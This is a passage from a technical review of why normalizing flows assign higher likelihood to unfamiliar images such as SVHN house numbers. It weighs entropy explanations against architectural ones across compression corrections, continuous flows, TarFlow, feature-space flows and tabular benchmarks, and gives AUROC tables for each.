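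Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracting the compressed length L(x), in bits per dimension, from the flow's score:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x).

A higher S means that the image is more likely to be OOD. Suppose a photograph compresses to 4.5 bits per dimension and the flow gives it 3.5, while a house number compresses to 2.8 and the flow gives it 2.4. The house number has the higher likelihood, but it also has the higher S, −0.4 compared with −1.0 for the photograph, because the flow improves on the compressor by less.

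S is also a likelihood ratio. A code that uses ℓ bits for an image corresponds to a model that gives the image a probability of 2^−ℓ, so S compares the flow with a model meant for all images. Serrà and colleagues suggest flagging an image when S is positive, meaning the compressor encodes it in fewer bits than the flow would.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain why such ratios help. If r is the second model, the average of log p(x) − log r(x) over Q is KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖model), because H(Q) appears in both log-likelihoods and cancels. This holds for every likelihood ratio, including those with a background model or a general image model. The second model's own errors remain, however. On average, S ranks the unfamiliar images correctly only if

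KL(Q‖model) − KL(P‖model) > KL(Q‖r) − KL(P‖r).

A compressor that is particularly inefficient on the unfamiliar images can hide the flow's surprisal on them. Serrà and colleagues' results for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 depend strongly on the compressor.

| Tested against | Likelihood | S with PNG | S with JPEG2000 | S with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
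| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |

For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.841 with PNG, 0.493 with JPEG2000 and 0.997 with FLIF. The paper also used training images as the in-distribution set, which inflates the AUROC. S separated CIFAR-10's training images from its test images with an AUROC of 0.618, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 comes from overfitting.

Serrà and colleagues report that larger Glows detect out-of-distribution images better, scoring 0.783 on SVHN with 16 steps per scale and 0.950 with 32. The paper labels both figures as PNG results, but elsewhere it gives the larger model 0.787 with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. The apparent benefit of doubling the model therefore probably comes from a change of compressor.

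Two groups repeated the correction with PNG in 2026. Bomatter and colleagues used a continuous flow, and Kim and Yoon used Glow and ResFlow.

| Trained on | Tested against | Bomatter and colleagues, likelihood | Bomatter and colleagues, S | Kim and Yoon, S with Glow | Kim and Yoon, S with ResFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.872 | 0.794 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.974 | 0.800 |
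| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.756 | 0.574 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.527 | 0.991 |

The 0.782 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN agrees closely with the original PNG result. For CelebA against SVHN, the correction made detection worse for Bomatter and colleagues but nearly solved the problem for Kim and Yoon's Glow. Serrà and colleagues never trained on CelebA, so there is no original figure for comparison. An AUROC of 0.077 would mean that PNG's code length exceeds the flow's by more on house numbers than on faces. Both groups used the same compression format, so the disagreement must come from the flows or from how each group shrank the faces to 32 × 32, which affects how well they compress.

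The last row shows a drawback of the correction. Likelihood alone separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly because the entropy difference helps, and removing that difference leaves the flow with less information for telling them apart.

### Would a perfect model rank house numbers lower?

The Gaussian example shows that a perfect model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to data like its training set, but not that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the density at a point is weak evidence of whether the point is unusual, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

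Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, with density 1.5 in the left half and 0.5 in the right half. A new coordinate for the same data stretches the left half threefold and squeezes the right half to a third of its length. The left half's probability of 0.75 then spreads over a length of 1.5, which gives a density of 0.5. The right half's probability of 0.25 fits into a length of 1/6, which gives a density of 1.5. The right half now has the higher density, although the data are the same.

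Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any strictly positive density and almost any desired score, some continuous invertible map makes the density at every point equal to that point's score. The map needs to change only one coordinate. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving a Gaussian distribution unchanged.

One of the paper's examples is a picture of 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints a much smaller share for white, but the densities it states require one in 1,001.) A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the near-black pixels' values fill a volume 1,000 times larger than the white pixels' values, so black and white have the same density, and a density threshold flags only the dark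 grey.

An invertible change of coordinates leaves the KL divergences in the entropy identity the same but can change the entropies of continuous distributions. In the Gaussian example, applying the cumulative distribution function of P makes the familiar data uniform. The entropy difference becomes −0.318 while the KL term remains 0.318, so the gap is zero. A likelihood ratio does not depend on the coordinates because the stretching factors cancel, and Le Lan and Dinh recommend it for that reason. Plain likelihood amounts to a likelihood ratio whose second model is uniform over pixel values.

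The argument is weaker for digital images, because they consist of integers and relabelling a finite list of images doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, where the arbitrary choices are in how people divide the data into categories.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to estimation error. They think it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero and separate the two sets completely. They reply to Le Lan and Dinh that no change of coordinates can make a zero density positive. Under this assumption, KL(Q‖model) is infinite for a perfect model, so the entropies no longer matter. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede the point and say that model fit may be part of the problem,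 since real models give house numbers finite log-likelihoods.

Later papers summarize this argument in conflicting ways. Bomatter and colleagues correctly say that Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to estimation error. Kim and Yoon cite the argument as showing that the reversal can arise even with a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues do show that a perfect model can be worse at detection than a flawed one, but only if the two distributions overlap, and they present this as a reason to doubt the overlap.

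Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to the typical-set explanation. Consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The sequence of 100 heads is outside the typical set, which contains sequences with about 75 heads. Yet it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any one sequence with exactly 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the set with the 100 heads would keep the set the same size and raise its probability, so they consider it arbitrary to call the 100 heads unusual and the other sequence normal.

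Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest Gaussian noise on either image set would make the distributions overlap. The usual dequantization noise does not, since it keeps every image inside its own unit box. But very little overlap is enough for a perfect model to assign higher likelihood to house numbers. The Glow scores correspond to about 6,300 bits for a typical house number and 10,600 for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. If one picture in a billion from the true CIFAR-10 source were a house number like those in SVHN, a perfect model would need about 6,300 + 30 bits for each particular house number, still some 4,300 fewer than for a typical photograph. The real Glow uses 7,339 bits for a house number, so the perfect model would give it an even higher likelihood.

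For the ranking to match what people expect, the source would have to produce house numbers less than once in about 2^4,300 pictures. No process that collects and labels photographs is that reliable, so the assumption of Zhang and colleagues must hold essentially exactly. It holds by definition if the CIFAR-10 distribution includes only photographs of its ten classes. A model trained on 50,000 pictures cannot distinguish such an exact exclusion from a very rare event.

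### Regions with high density and little probability

A density can be high where samples almost never fall, as at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, relate this to an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can vary while remaining the same kind of image. A picture with large flat areas has far fewer such directions than a detailed photograph.

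The probability of a region is its average density times its volume. For example, a distribution could have density 0.99 on a square of side 1 and density 10 on a separate strip of length 1 and width 0.001. The strip's density is about ten times higher, but its probability is only 0.01, so on average 99 out of 100 samples come from the square. The volume shrinks further if a region is thin in more directions. A width of 0.1 in each of ten directions reduces it by a factor of 10¹⁰. Images have thousands of pixel values, so a region around simple images can have an enormous density and still contain almost no probability.

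The detector of Kamkari and colleagues therefore uses separate thresholds for the likelihood and the estimated intrinsic dimension. An image with a high likelihood counts as OOD if its intrinsic dimension is low. They report that this clearly outperforms likelihood alone. Their estimator for diffusion models gives quite different dimensions from established methods, but they think detection still works because only the order of the estimates matters. Bomatter and colleagues point out that the estimate requires a flow's full Jacobian, which is feasible to compute for Glow but takes too much computation for large modern flows.

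The geometric account explains why a Glow trained on photographs never generates house numbers, and it fits either side of the dispute over perfect models. The Glow gives all house numbers together a probability of about 2^−1,020, by the earlier count, which could be an estimation error or an accurate probability for a rare event. The detector's success supports the account only weakly, because intrinsic dimension presumably rises with image complexity, so a detector that measured complexity might also work.

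### Adding noise to house numbers

If low entropy gives house numbers their advantage, raising their entropy should remove it. This is why Kim and Yoon added noise to SVHN images, which restored the expected ranking at a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the gap between familiar and noisy unfamiliar images is at least

(D/2) log(exp(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖model),

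where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and D the number of pixel values. The bound increases with σ and leaves out KL(Q‖model), which nobody can control without knowing the unfamiliar images.

The entropy of the added noise explains why the ranking recovers at a standard deviation of around 0.01. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.67 grey levels, or 0.0104 on the 0 to 1 scale, has an entropy of 3.464 bits per value, which equals the CIFAR-10 test score of the 2018 Glow. Adding independent noise to an image set can't leave it with less entropy than the noise alone, so no model can score the noisy house numbers better than 3.464 on average. Any density model would have lost its preference for house numbers by this point, so the experiment reveals little about flows in particular.

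To turn this into a detector, Kim and Yoon needed to add more noise to unfamiliar images without knowing which ones they were. They computed a feature vector for each test image with a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet. They then found λ, the highest cosine similarity between this vector and those of the training images, and added noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ). This is about 5 grey levels at λ = 0.95 and about 20 at λ = 0.80. The detector's score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image.

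In a second version, they discarded the image and gave the flow only Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 × (1 − λ). The table gives AUROCs with ResFlow.

| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
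| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy matters more than content in determining which images a flow assigns high likelihood. The noise-only result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A flow assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise, so its output ranks the images almost exactly as the ResNet's similarity does, and the last two columns differ by at most 0.001. All the information about content comes from the ResNet, and the flow only measures how strong the noise is. The result does show that a flow ranks inputs that contain no picture, and that its scores for them follow their entropy.

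Kim and Yoon don't claim to outperform similarity alone. To test whether the flow adds anything, they replaced the ResNet's similarities with random numbers that separated the two sets only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.76. Including the flow's likelihood on the noisy images raised the AUROC to 0.82 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Without noise, the same flow's likelihood reaches 0.997 on that pair, so the noise had removed most of the flow's ability to separate the two sets.

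Another experiment by Kim and Yoon shows that entropy alone doesn't determine the ranking. They trained Glows on several image sets and tested each on pure Gaussian noise of increasing strength. The Glow trained on SVHN began to reject the noise at a lower strength than the one trained on CIFAR-10, as expected from SVHN's lower entropy. The one trained on CelebA behaved much like the SVHN model, although Kim and Yoon consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's. They suspect this is due to the KL divergence between the noise and the flow, which their bound leaves out.

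The clothing row also disagrees with earlier work. Kim and Yoon list FashionMNIST against MNIST among the known failures, but in their tests plain likelihood scored 0.880 with ResFlow and 0.736 with Glow. Kirichenko and colleagues had measured 0.133. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images to 32 × 32 and copied the grey values into three colour channels, which may have changed what the flows learned.

### Weighing entropy against architecture

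Entropy explains why SVHN gets higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two a flow was trained on, and why the effect also appears in models without coupling layers. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that image complexity strongly affects diffusion models too, most clearly in the part of their likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels, where the model restores fine detail. When Osada and colleagues simplified photographs step by step, all five of their flows assigned them higher likelihood, as this account predicts.

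House-number images get higher likelihood because their pixels are easier to predict, which is a property of the images. The neighbour-prediction account of coupling layers does not by itself explain which images get higher likelihood.

But the images' entropy stays the same when the model changes. Negative training, the cycle-mask, the bottleneck and the fully connected Glow all changed the rankings, and they must have done this through the KL terms. Only an account of the model can explain these changes.

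The architecture also explains why KL(Q‖model) is so small. A model that assigned equal probability to every possible image would need 8 bits per dimension for house numbers, about 5.9 more than the Glow trained on them. If the Glow trained on photographs had learned nothing that carried over, it would need roughly that many extra bits, which would easily outweigh the entropy difference of about 1.4. It actually needs 0.332 extra bits, because rules for predicting a pixel from its neighbours work on house numbers too. The same flow scores random inputs at 15.773 bits. If those inputs were uniform noise with an entropy of 8 bits, the other 7.8 are KL divergence, which comes entirely from the flow.

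So a flow without this bias could rank photographs above house numbers, but it would have to use at least 4,300 extra bits on each house number instead of about 1,000, and maximum likelihood training does not favor that. The model matters more when image sets have similar entropies. Serrà and colleagues found that CelebA portraits compress slightly better than CIFAR-10 photographs in most comparisons, yet their Glow model gave the photographs the higher likelihood 62% of the time.

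## Other kinds of flow and other kinds of input

Coupling layers predict hidden pixels from visible ones, and some image sets have less entropy than others. Experiments on RealNVP and Glow alone cannot separate their effects on likelihood, because both models apply coupling layers to pixels. One control is to use a different model on pixels, and another is to keep the coupling layers and change the input. A few results exist for the first control. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders also show the reversal, and residual and integer flows gave simplified photographs higher likelihood.

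### Continuous flows

A continuous flow carries an image to its latent code along a smooth path, and a neural network supplies the direction of travel at each moment. Bomatter and colleagues trained theirs by flow matching. They mixed each training image x with Gaussian noise z of the same size, x_t = (1 − t)z + tx, at a random time t between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the image). The network received the mixture and t, and learned to predict the direction x − z, with the squared error as its loss. Following the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into an image, and following them backwards gives an image's code. The mixing formula fixes the training paths in advance, whereas older flows learn their own, as Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow*. If v is the predicted direction, the log-likelihood is

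log p(x) = log p(z) − ∫₀¹ div v(x_t, t) dt.

The divergence, div v, is the rate at which the motion spreads neighbouring points apart, so the integral, including its minus sign, is the volume term. The training loss contains neither term.

For Gaussian data with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best v makes the integral equal log σ. The volume term is then −log σ and the code is x/σ, as in the one-weight flow z = ax. Images are harder to analyse, but x − z equals (x − x_t)/(1 − t), so predicting the direction amounts to predicting the clean image from a noisy one. The volume term is large when each restored pixel depends little on its own noisy value. In a smooth patch the network can restore a pixel from its neighbours, so a continuous flow can benefit from the neighbour rule without any masks. Confirming that it does would require measurements inside a trained flow.

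Bomatter and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again, on each of three datasets. The table compares the U-Net's AUROCs with those Kirichenko and colleagues measured with Glow. The last column shows a separate test on the latent codes.

| Trained on | Tested against | Glow, likelihood | Continuous flow, likelihood | Continuous flow, code test |
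|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.055 | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.529 | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.728 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.179 | 0.986 |

The reversal therefore still occurs without coupling layers and without maximum likelihood training. The two kinds of flow have scores within 0.05 of each other on five of the six pairs, and both score far below 0.5 on CelebA against SVHN.

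Another experiment used the CIFAR-10-C benchmark, which applies 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 test photographs without changing their subjects. The continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10 generally gave blurred and washed-out photographs higher likelihood than the originals, with AUROCs of 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for reduced contrast. It gave photographs with any of the four kinds of noise lower likelihood, with AUROCs of 1.00. Among the pooled test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the 150 with the lowest likelihood were all from CIFAR-10.

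### Testing whether one code looks like noise

The last column of the table comes from a detector called Signal in the Noise, which ignores the volume term. If an image's code is a typical draw from a standard Gaussian, its 3,072 entries look like 3,072 independent draws from one bell curve. A single image therefore supplies a large statistical sample. The detector computes two statistics:

1. The Anderson-Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the sorted entries is from the bell curve.
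2. The second statistic uses the power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency in the code. For independent Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of these strengths equals their mean, so the ratio of the two is 1. Repeating patterns concentrate the strength in a few frequencies and push the ratio above 1.

Bomatter and colleagues rank each of the two statistics against its values on held-out familiar images and use the higher rank as the score. The second statistic depends on relations between entries, which the likelihood does not measure.

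The AUROC rose from 0.105 to 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.179 to 0.986 for CelebA against SVHN. So the codes of house numbers differ detectably from Gaussian noise, even though the flow gives house numbers high likelihood. On the damaged photographs, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood. The detector did worst on reduced contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64).

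The theoretical argument for the detector is that a flow preserves probability, so images that the flow would almost never generate must have codes in a region that Gaussian noise almost never reaches. But such a region can have any shape, and two statistics can detect only some of the ways a code might be unusual. The AUROC of 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA suggests that many portraits have codes that pass both checks.

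The detector also raises false alarms on familiar photographs with large, flat backgrounds, because these backgrounds remain visible in the code. This is a weakness in the model of the familiar images, since the codes of photographs like the training data should look like noise. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the U-Net is the cause. A convolutional network gives nearly the same output wherever its input is the same, so the pixels of a perfectly flat area would move together and end with similar codes. Dequantization noise would make the pixels differ slightly, but the network would have to stretch those differences a great deal to make the codes look like noise.

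### Flows that predict one patch at a time

The strongest recent flows on pixels, TarFlow and its successors, keep the arithmetic of the coupling layer but replace its mask. Zhai and colleagues cut an image into square patches and arrange them in a sequence. With patches of 4 × 4 pixels, a 64 × 64 colour image becomes 256 patches of 48 values each. Each block of the flow leaves the first patch unchanged and transforms every later patch by

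yᵢ = (xᵢ + tᵢ) exp(sᵢ),

where a Transformer computes tᵢ and sᵢ from the patches before patch i. The next block uses the opposite order. The volume term is again the sum of all the values of s.

The earlier derivation for a single coupling layer holds the visible values fixed and uses only this formula, so it also applies here, with earlier patches in place of visible pixels. Images whose patches are easy to predict should therefore get high likelihood, and a TarFlow trained on CIFAR-10 should assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, as Glow does.

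Two features of the design could weaken the effect. First, a single block treats the values inside a 4 × 4 patch as independent, and the corner pixel farthest from the earlier patches is four pixels away from the nearest visible one. Later blocks can partly make up for this through co-adaptation. Second, the Transformer has no built-in preference for close neighbours. The fully connected Glow lacked that preference too, but its likelihoods for colour photographs still agreed closely with those of convolutional Glows. The PixelCNN, which also predicts an image piece by piece in a fixed order, does show the reversal.

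Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *STARFlow* that three or more such blocks with alternating orders can approximate any continuous density. With only two blocks, the distribution of almost every value given the earlier ones is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians. Such flows can therefore represent the ranking people expect, as RealNVP could under negative training, but that doesn't mean ordinary training will produce it.

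No published study appears to have trained TarFlow, STARFlow or their successors on one image set and compared the likelihoods they assign to that set and to another, so the prediction is untested.

### What training noise does to the likelihood

A cross-dataset test would first have to decide which likelihood to compare. Zhai and colleagues use the usual dequantization noise when they measure bits per dimension. To generate good images, they train instead with Gaussian noise of standard deviation about 0.05 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which is about 6.4 grey levels, or 22 times the standard deviation of dequantization noise. One reason they give is that, without this noise, the reverse network learns from the codes of a limited set of images but must then handle fresh Gaussian draws, which fill the space much more densely.

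Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that a flow trained on noisy images gives exact likelihoods only for such images. The sampling procedure removes the noise in a final step, which the change-of-variables formula doesn't cover. A clean image is itself unfamiliar input, because it lacks the noise that every training image had.

Adding noise to both image sets before scoring them would probably shrink SVHN's lead in likelihood without removing it. Glow's prediction errors are about 2.7 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on SVHN. If independent noise of 6.4 grey levels simply adds to these errors, they grow to about 6.9 and 6.5, and SVHN's lead falls from roughly one bit per dimension to about 0.09, which is still about 275 bits for an image of CIFAR-10's size. The real lead would probably be somewhat larger, because noise on the neighbouring pixels makes detailed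 photographs harder to predict than flat ones.

Noise also changes what the flow learns. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* describes a "noise dilemma" in which a TarFlow trained with little noise generates rich texture but poor overall structure, while one trained with heavy noise generates good structure but blurred detail. This fits the view that fine detail dominates the likelihood of clean images. Heavy noise hides the detail, so a larger share of the likelihood the flow can still gain comes from the image's layout. The paper's model, iTARFlow, trains on a range of noise levels and takes the level as an input. It therefore assigns an image a different likelihood at each level, so the ranking of two image sets could in principle depend on the level chosen.

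STARFlow models compressed images instead of pixels. A pretrained autoencoder compresses each 256 × 256 image to a 32 × 32 grid, and its decoder supplies the fine detail. STARFlow adds noise of standard deviation 0.3 to the grid. Its likelihood is the density of the grid, so the results for pixels don't necessarily apply.

### How much these flows learn about content

The evidence on semantic content comes from classification. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Flowing Backwards*, used a TarFlow that takes each ImageNet picture's class as an extra input. To classify a picture, they gave the flow an equal blend of all 1,000 classes and computed which class, if given more weight, would raise the picture's likelihood fastest. This method needs no extra training, and at 64 × 64 it found the right class for 39.97% of validation pictures, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

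They then added a second training loss that runs the flow backwards from code to image and pulls the features inside the flow's blocks towards a pretrained vision model's features for the same picture. Accuracy rose to 57.02%, and the generated pictures improved as well. Chen and colleagues conclude that likelihood training alone often fails to produce semantically meaningful features. For a TarFlow trained on autoencoder outputs, accuracy fell from 45.97% to 40.22% between 400,000 and one million training steps, although the generated pictures improved.

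An accuracy of 40% still means that the flow has learned a lot about objects. The likelihood barely reflects this, because the class of an ImageNet picture carries at most log₂ 1000, or about 10, bits of information on average. At TarFlow's 2.99 bits per dimension, the whole picture takes about 36,700 bits. Classification works because it compares likelihoods of the same picture under different classes, so the bits that encode pixel detail largely cancel, much as they do in a likelihood ratio.

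Chen and colleagues also varied which blocks they aligned. Aligning the two blocks closest to the image gave the highest accuracy, 61.63%, but hardly improved the generated pictures. They argue that these blocks specialize in low-level spatial statistics, and that forcing them to represent objects interferes with this. In Glow, too, the early scales contained most of the low-level information.

### Coupling-layer flows on image features

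The second kind of control keeps RealNVP but replaces pixels as its input. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through an ImageNet-trained EfficientNet classifier and kept the 1,792 features it computes for each image. They trained RealNVPs with eight coupling layers and fully connected st-networks on these features.

| Trained on | Tested against | RealNVP on pixels | RealNVP on features |
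|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Every pair now has the expected ranking. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that high dimensionality alone does not explain the failure on pixels. The flows still used affine coupling layers and maximum likelihood, so neither is enough to produce the reversal.

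Besides the input, the experiment changed the st-networks from convolutional to fully connected. EfficientNet was trained on more than a million labelled photographs, so its features contain knowledge about objects that a flow trained on pixels never receives. It also discards most of the fine detail that accounts for nearly all of an image's likelihood. The result shows that a coupling-layer flow can rank images sensibly when another network has already separated them by content, but it is weaker evidence of what the flow contributes.

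CIFAR-10 against SVHN remains by far the weakest pair, although house numbers differ greatly in content from photographs of animals and objects. The opposite direction reaches 0.9998. Entropy could produce the same asymmetry on features as on pixels. If the features of house numbers vary less than those of ten kinds of objects and animals, the entropy difference still favours SVHN, but the difference in content is large enough on features to outweigh it most of the time.

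In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) trained a flow with four affine coupling layers on the features of a ResNet18 classifier. The familiar images were CT slices of the abdomen seen along the body's axis. The flow reached an AUROC of 0.938 against eight other sets of medical images, compared with 0.881 for the best of ten rival detectors. It averaged 0.902 against the four most similar sets. It scored 0.990 and 0.979 on the two chest X-ray sets, so abdominal CT slices from other angles must have been the hard cases. On a second benchmark of brain scans, its AUROC was 0.846. A flow on features can therefore compete with specialized detectors, but its success depends on what the classifier has learned to distinguish.

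### Tables of numbers

Tabular data, such as rows of sensor readings, provide a control without a pretrained network. Kirichenko and colleagues used two particle physics datasets, HEPMASS with 15 columns and MINIBOONE with 50. Each has a signal class and a background class. They trained a RealNVP on one class and treated the other as unfamiliar.

| Trained on | HEPMASS | MINIBOONE |
|---|---|---|
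| Background | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Signal | 0.707 | 0.876 |

The familiar class had the higher average likelihood in all four cases, although the histograms overlapped heavily.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) ran a much larger test in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* They compared the likelihood of a NICE flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained the flow on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies, repeating each run ten times. For each method, they used the same setting on every dataset and chose it for the best average AUROC on those same datasets, so every method's figures are somewhat inflated.

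The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, ahead of 0.836 for the next best method. It scored below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one of them, yeast, where its AUROC was 0.465. Yeast was also hard for the other methods, since eight of the 13 scored below 0.5 there and the best reached only 0.632.

Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC by itself may only mean that a dataset is hard. They therefore count a failure of likelihood only if more than a set share of the other methods beat the flow and even the narrowest of those wins exceeds a set margin. The second condition is very strict, because a single method that barely beats the flow prevents a failure from counting. This strictness makes no difference here, because the largest margin by which any method beat the flow was 0.166, and the margins they set ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. According to the paper, Glow on CIFAR-10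 against SVHN would count as a failure, because other methods exceed an AUROC of 0.9 on that pair.

NICE, a constant-volume flow, did better than RealNVP on every average measure in these tables, so a varying volume term seems to have little value here. But constant volume can't be the reason for NICE's good ranking, because the constant-volume Glow still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs.

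Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from images. First, tables have fewer dimensions, usually under 100. As in the earlier example with two Gaussians, a small per-feature advantage for unfamiliar data adds up over thousands of independent features, so the unfamiliar data almost always gets the higher likelihood.

The second explanation is that table columns are less strongly related than pixels. The measure used is each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension divided by its number of columns or pixel values. This ratio is 0.02 or less for four image datasets and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four of the tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow came third or worse, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but this is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the 19 tables on which the flow did better. The ratio is also low for image features, yet the flow scored 0.953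 on the CIFAR-10 features in ADBench, which have a ratio of about 0.045.

### Images without neighbouring pixels

The paper's most informative experiment for images uses independent component analysis, which represents each image as a list of coefficients that are as independent as possible. Kim and colleagues kept between 30 and 1,024 coefficients and trained RealNVPs with fully connected networks on them.

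| Trained on | Tested against | 1,024 coefficients | 256 coefficients | 30 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

With fewer coefficients, all four results move towards 0.5, as the first explanation predicts, but none crosses it. An input of 30 coefficients is no longer than a row in many tables, yet images of house numbers still usually score higher than photographs, so low dimension alone can't explain why likelihood works on tables.

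The flows in this experiment had no neighbouring pixels to use, and their networks had no built-in preference for nearby inputs, but the reversal persisted. A likely reason is that the method usually rescales the coefficients to unit variance on the images used to fit it. The coefficients for fine detail would then be unusually small for smooth images, and even a plain Gaussian model would give those images high density. This supports the view that the images determine the direction of the ranking. A coupling-layer flow on pixels picks up the difference between the images by predicting pixels from their neighbours, while other models pick it up in other ways.

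Some of the good results on tables may also come from the choice of anomalies. An anomaly in a table is often a row with extreme or scattered values, and scattered data have high entropy, which lowers their average likelihood. Detection is easy for the same reason when a flow is trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The two physics datasets are a fairer comparison because Kirichenko and colleagues tested them in both directions. Swapping the classes changes the sign of the entropy difference, yet the familiar class received the higher likelihood each time. On those tables, the classes differ enough in their Kullback-Leibler terms to outweigh any difference in entropy, which is not true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN as pixels.
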